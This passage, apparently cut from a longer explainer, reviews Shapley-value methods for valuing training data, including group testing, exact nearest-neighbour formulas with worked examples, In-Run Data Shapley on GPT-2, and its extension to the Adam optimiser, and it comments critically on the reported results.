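The third step imposes efficiency. Wang and Jia simplify the method by adding an imaginary record that never changes the utility. Its true score is zero, so each real record's score equals its difference from the imaginary record's score, and no further solving is needed. This roughly halves the number of runs that the theory requires, but the scores no longer satisfy efficiency exactly. D's score is also zero only on average, because its estimate compares models trained on different coalitions.

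| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | Exact | On average | Exact | Exact with shared orders |
| Random orders with truncation | Within the tolerance | On average | Exact | Approximate |
| Group testing with an imaginary record | On average | On average | On average | Exact with shared coalitions |

Group testing works less well in practice than in theory. With 1,000 records, only about 13% of the models contain exactly one of any given pair, so most runs provide no information about that pair. Wang and Jia report that several studies, including their own, found no clear gain over sampling random orders, which measures contributions directly and so keeps the variance low when n is small.

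*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) loosens the Shapley fairness axioms so that estimates can satisfy them. A record whose true score is zero must get an estimate within a set margin of zero. If one record is never less useful than another and sometimes more useful, its estimate may fall below the other's by no more than the sum of their error margins. An estimator passes if these and similar conditions all hold together with at least a chosen probability. An analyst can check whether her budget for training runs is large enough to meet this standard.

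### Exact scores for nearest neighbours

For one family of models, no sampling is necessary. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, restate a formula that Jia and colleagues found in 2019. The utility for one test case is the share of its K nearest training records that have the right label. Number the training records from nearest to farthest, and let y(i) be 1 if record i has the right label and 0 otherwise. Then

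s(n) = y(n) / max(K, n)

s(i) = s(i + 1) + [y(i) − y(i + 1)] / K × min(K, i) / i

The analyst starts with the farthest record and works inwards. Two adjacent records differ in value only if they have different labels, and the difference arises only when fewer than K nearer records are already present, since otherwise neither gets a vote. The factor min(K, i)/i is the probability that fewer than K nearer records are present.

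Suppose K = 1 and, of three training records, the nearest and farthest have the right label and the middle one has the wrong label. The farthest scores 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The scores add up to 1, as they should, because the full set gets the test case right. Sorting the records by distance takes most of the computation. Because Shapley values are additive, the scores for single test cases can be combined into scores for a whole test set.

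These are exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, so all four properties hold. An analyst who uses them to price data for a neural network is applying values from a different game, and Wang and colleagues note in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that nobody knows how closely the two games agree.

Even here, someone has to decide what a small coalition is worth. The 2019 formula divides the votes by K when there are fewer than K records to vote. With K = 5, a single record with the right label has a utility of 0.2, although a classifier trained on it alone would be right every time. Wang and Jia divide by the number of records present instead and give the empty coalition the accuracy of a random guess. Take two training records, one with the right label and one with the wrong label:

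| Utility | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Votes divided by K = 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Votes divided by records present | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The mislabelled record looks useless under the first utility but harmful under the second. The second utility worked better for finding wrong labels on most of the data sets that Wang and Jia tried. The minimum size that Diehl and Wilson vary is a similar choice, but in this case one option is better justified than the other.

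### Scoring a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley, the method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoids retraining by treating each training step as a small cooperative game. It then adds up each example's scores across the steps, which is valid because the Shapley value is additive.

1. A coalition is any part of the batch used in one step, and its utility is the fall in test loss if only those records had moved the parameters. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would give helpful records negative scores.)
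2. One step changes the parameters very little, so a straight-line approximation of the loss works well. With step size η, the fall in loss is about η times the sum of g(test) · g(z) over the coalition, where g is the gradient, as in influence functions. In a plain sum, a record adds the same amount to every coalition. Its Shapley value is therefore η × g(test) · g(z), with no coalitions left to average.
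3. A closer approximation includes the curvature of the test loss, given by its Hessian H. The record's score becomes η × g(test) · g(z) − (η²/2) × g(z)ᵀ H G, where G is the sum of all the gradients in the batch. The new term covers the overlap between records, and the Shapley value splits each pair's overlap equally.
4. Sum each record's scores over all the steps. A record outside the batch is a null player in that step and gets zero.

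An example with three training records, 1, 1 and 4, illustrates the difference between the two approximations. The prediction starts at 0, the correct test answer is 2, the loss is the squared error and the step size is 0.05. The records' gradients are −2, −2 and −8, so one step on their sum moves the prediction to 0.6 and lowers the test loss from 4 to 1.96.

| Approximation | Each 1 | The 4 | Total |
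|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| With curvature | 0.34 | 1.36 | 2.04 |

The second row adds up to the true fall of 2.04 because a squared error has no higher-order terms. For GPT-2, the straight-line approximation was usually within 10% of the true change in loss at a step, and the version that includes curvature was within 4%. More copies of a record in the batch would make the second term larger and lower the score of each copy.

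Computing a separate gradient for each record would slow training enormously, so Wang and colleagues use an identity that avoids it. In a simple layer of a network, a record's gradient is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's input a and the error signal b passed back through the network. The dot product of two records' gradients is then (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂). Ordinary training already computes both lists, so the engineer only has to add the test example to the batch. The straight-line scores add almost no training time, and the scores with curvature make training about twice as slow. Both were more than 30 times faster than the direct method.

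"Data Shapley in One Training Run" describes an experiment that trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, removed every text with a negative score and trained again. The new run needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering by influence functions also helped, but slightly less. In another test, GPT-4 wrote variations on a training text, and the original was ranked among roughly 320,000 texts for each variation. When the variation was heavily reworded, the original's average rank was 32. When it was a new story on a similar topic, the average rank was about 142, compared with 292 for influence functions and nearly 21,000 for a search by shared words.

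Wang and colleagues conclude that copyright owners may deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The test supports the weaker claim that related texts helped the model with that story. Ranks don't show how much each text contributed, so a text that ranked high among the 320,000 could still account for a tiny share of the total.

The scores also changed during the run. When the test text was about mathematics, general web pages helped for the first few steps, then briefly had a negative value, and finally contributed almost nothing. Papers from a research archive ended up with by far the largest share. Scores based on retraining can't show these changes, since they measure only the finished models.

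### A different question

In-Run Data Shapley scores data on the actual training run instead of averaging over retrained models, so it suits a company that wants to know which texts shaped a model it has deployed. It also removes two of the problems above, because it does not require valuing a model trained on three records, and its scores do not depend on a random sample of data orderings.

In-run Shapley scores depend on the training run, as TracIn's do, so two copies of a record in different batches can get different credit. This does not violate symmetry, because the two copies are not interchangeable in the in-run game, but their owners may not be persuaded. The test examples must also be ready before training starts, unless the engineer saves intermediate versions of the model and approximates the scores from those. Wang and colleagues still recommend retraining to value data for a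 learning method in general, or when the method does not learn in steps.

Wang and colleagues' formulas assume plain gradient descent, which they treat as a stand-in for Adam, the optimiser used to train most large models. Adam scales each parameter's step by a running record of past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives scores for Adam itself by holding this record fixed within each step. In a test on single steps, these scores correlated above 0.99 with the measured changes in loss. The paper gives a correlation of 0.84 for the stand-in in this test, but 0.74 and 0.11 elsewhere, so it is hard to say how inaccurate the stand-in is. Training with the new scores ran at about 95% of normal speed.

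Ding and colleagues repeated the rewording test with a smaller language model and about 1,000 texts. When the test text was a partial exact copy of the original, the original's average rank was 3.4 with the Adam scores and 166 with the stand-in. Wang and colleagues had found that the original ranked first among 320,000 with the stand-in. The two studies used different models and amounts of training, but a method that finds an exact copy so easily in one setup and not in the other needs more testing.

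They also estimated retraining-based Shapley values with plain gradient descent and again with Adam, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.058. They conclude that a record's value depends on the optimiser. That is probably true, but in Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 test, random training seeds alone reduced the agreement between Shapley rankings to almost nothing. Comparing two sets of Adam scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from the optimiser.
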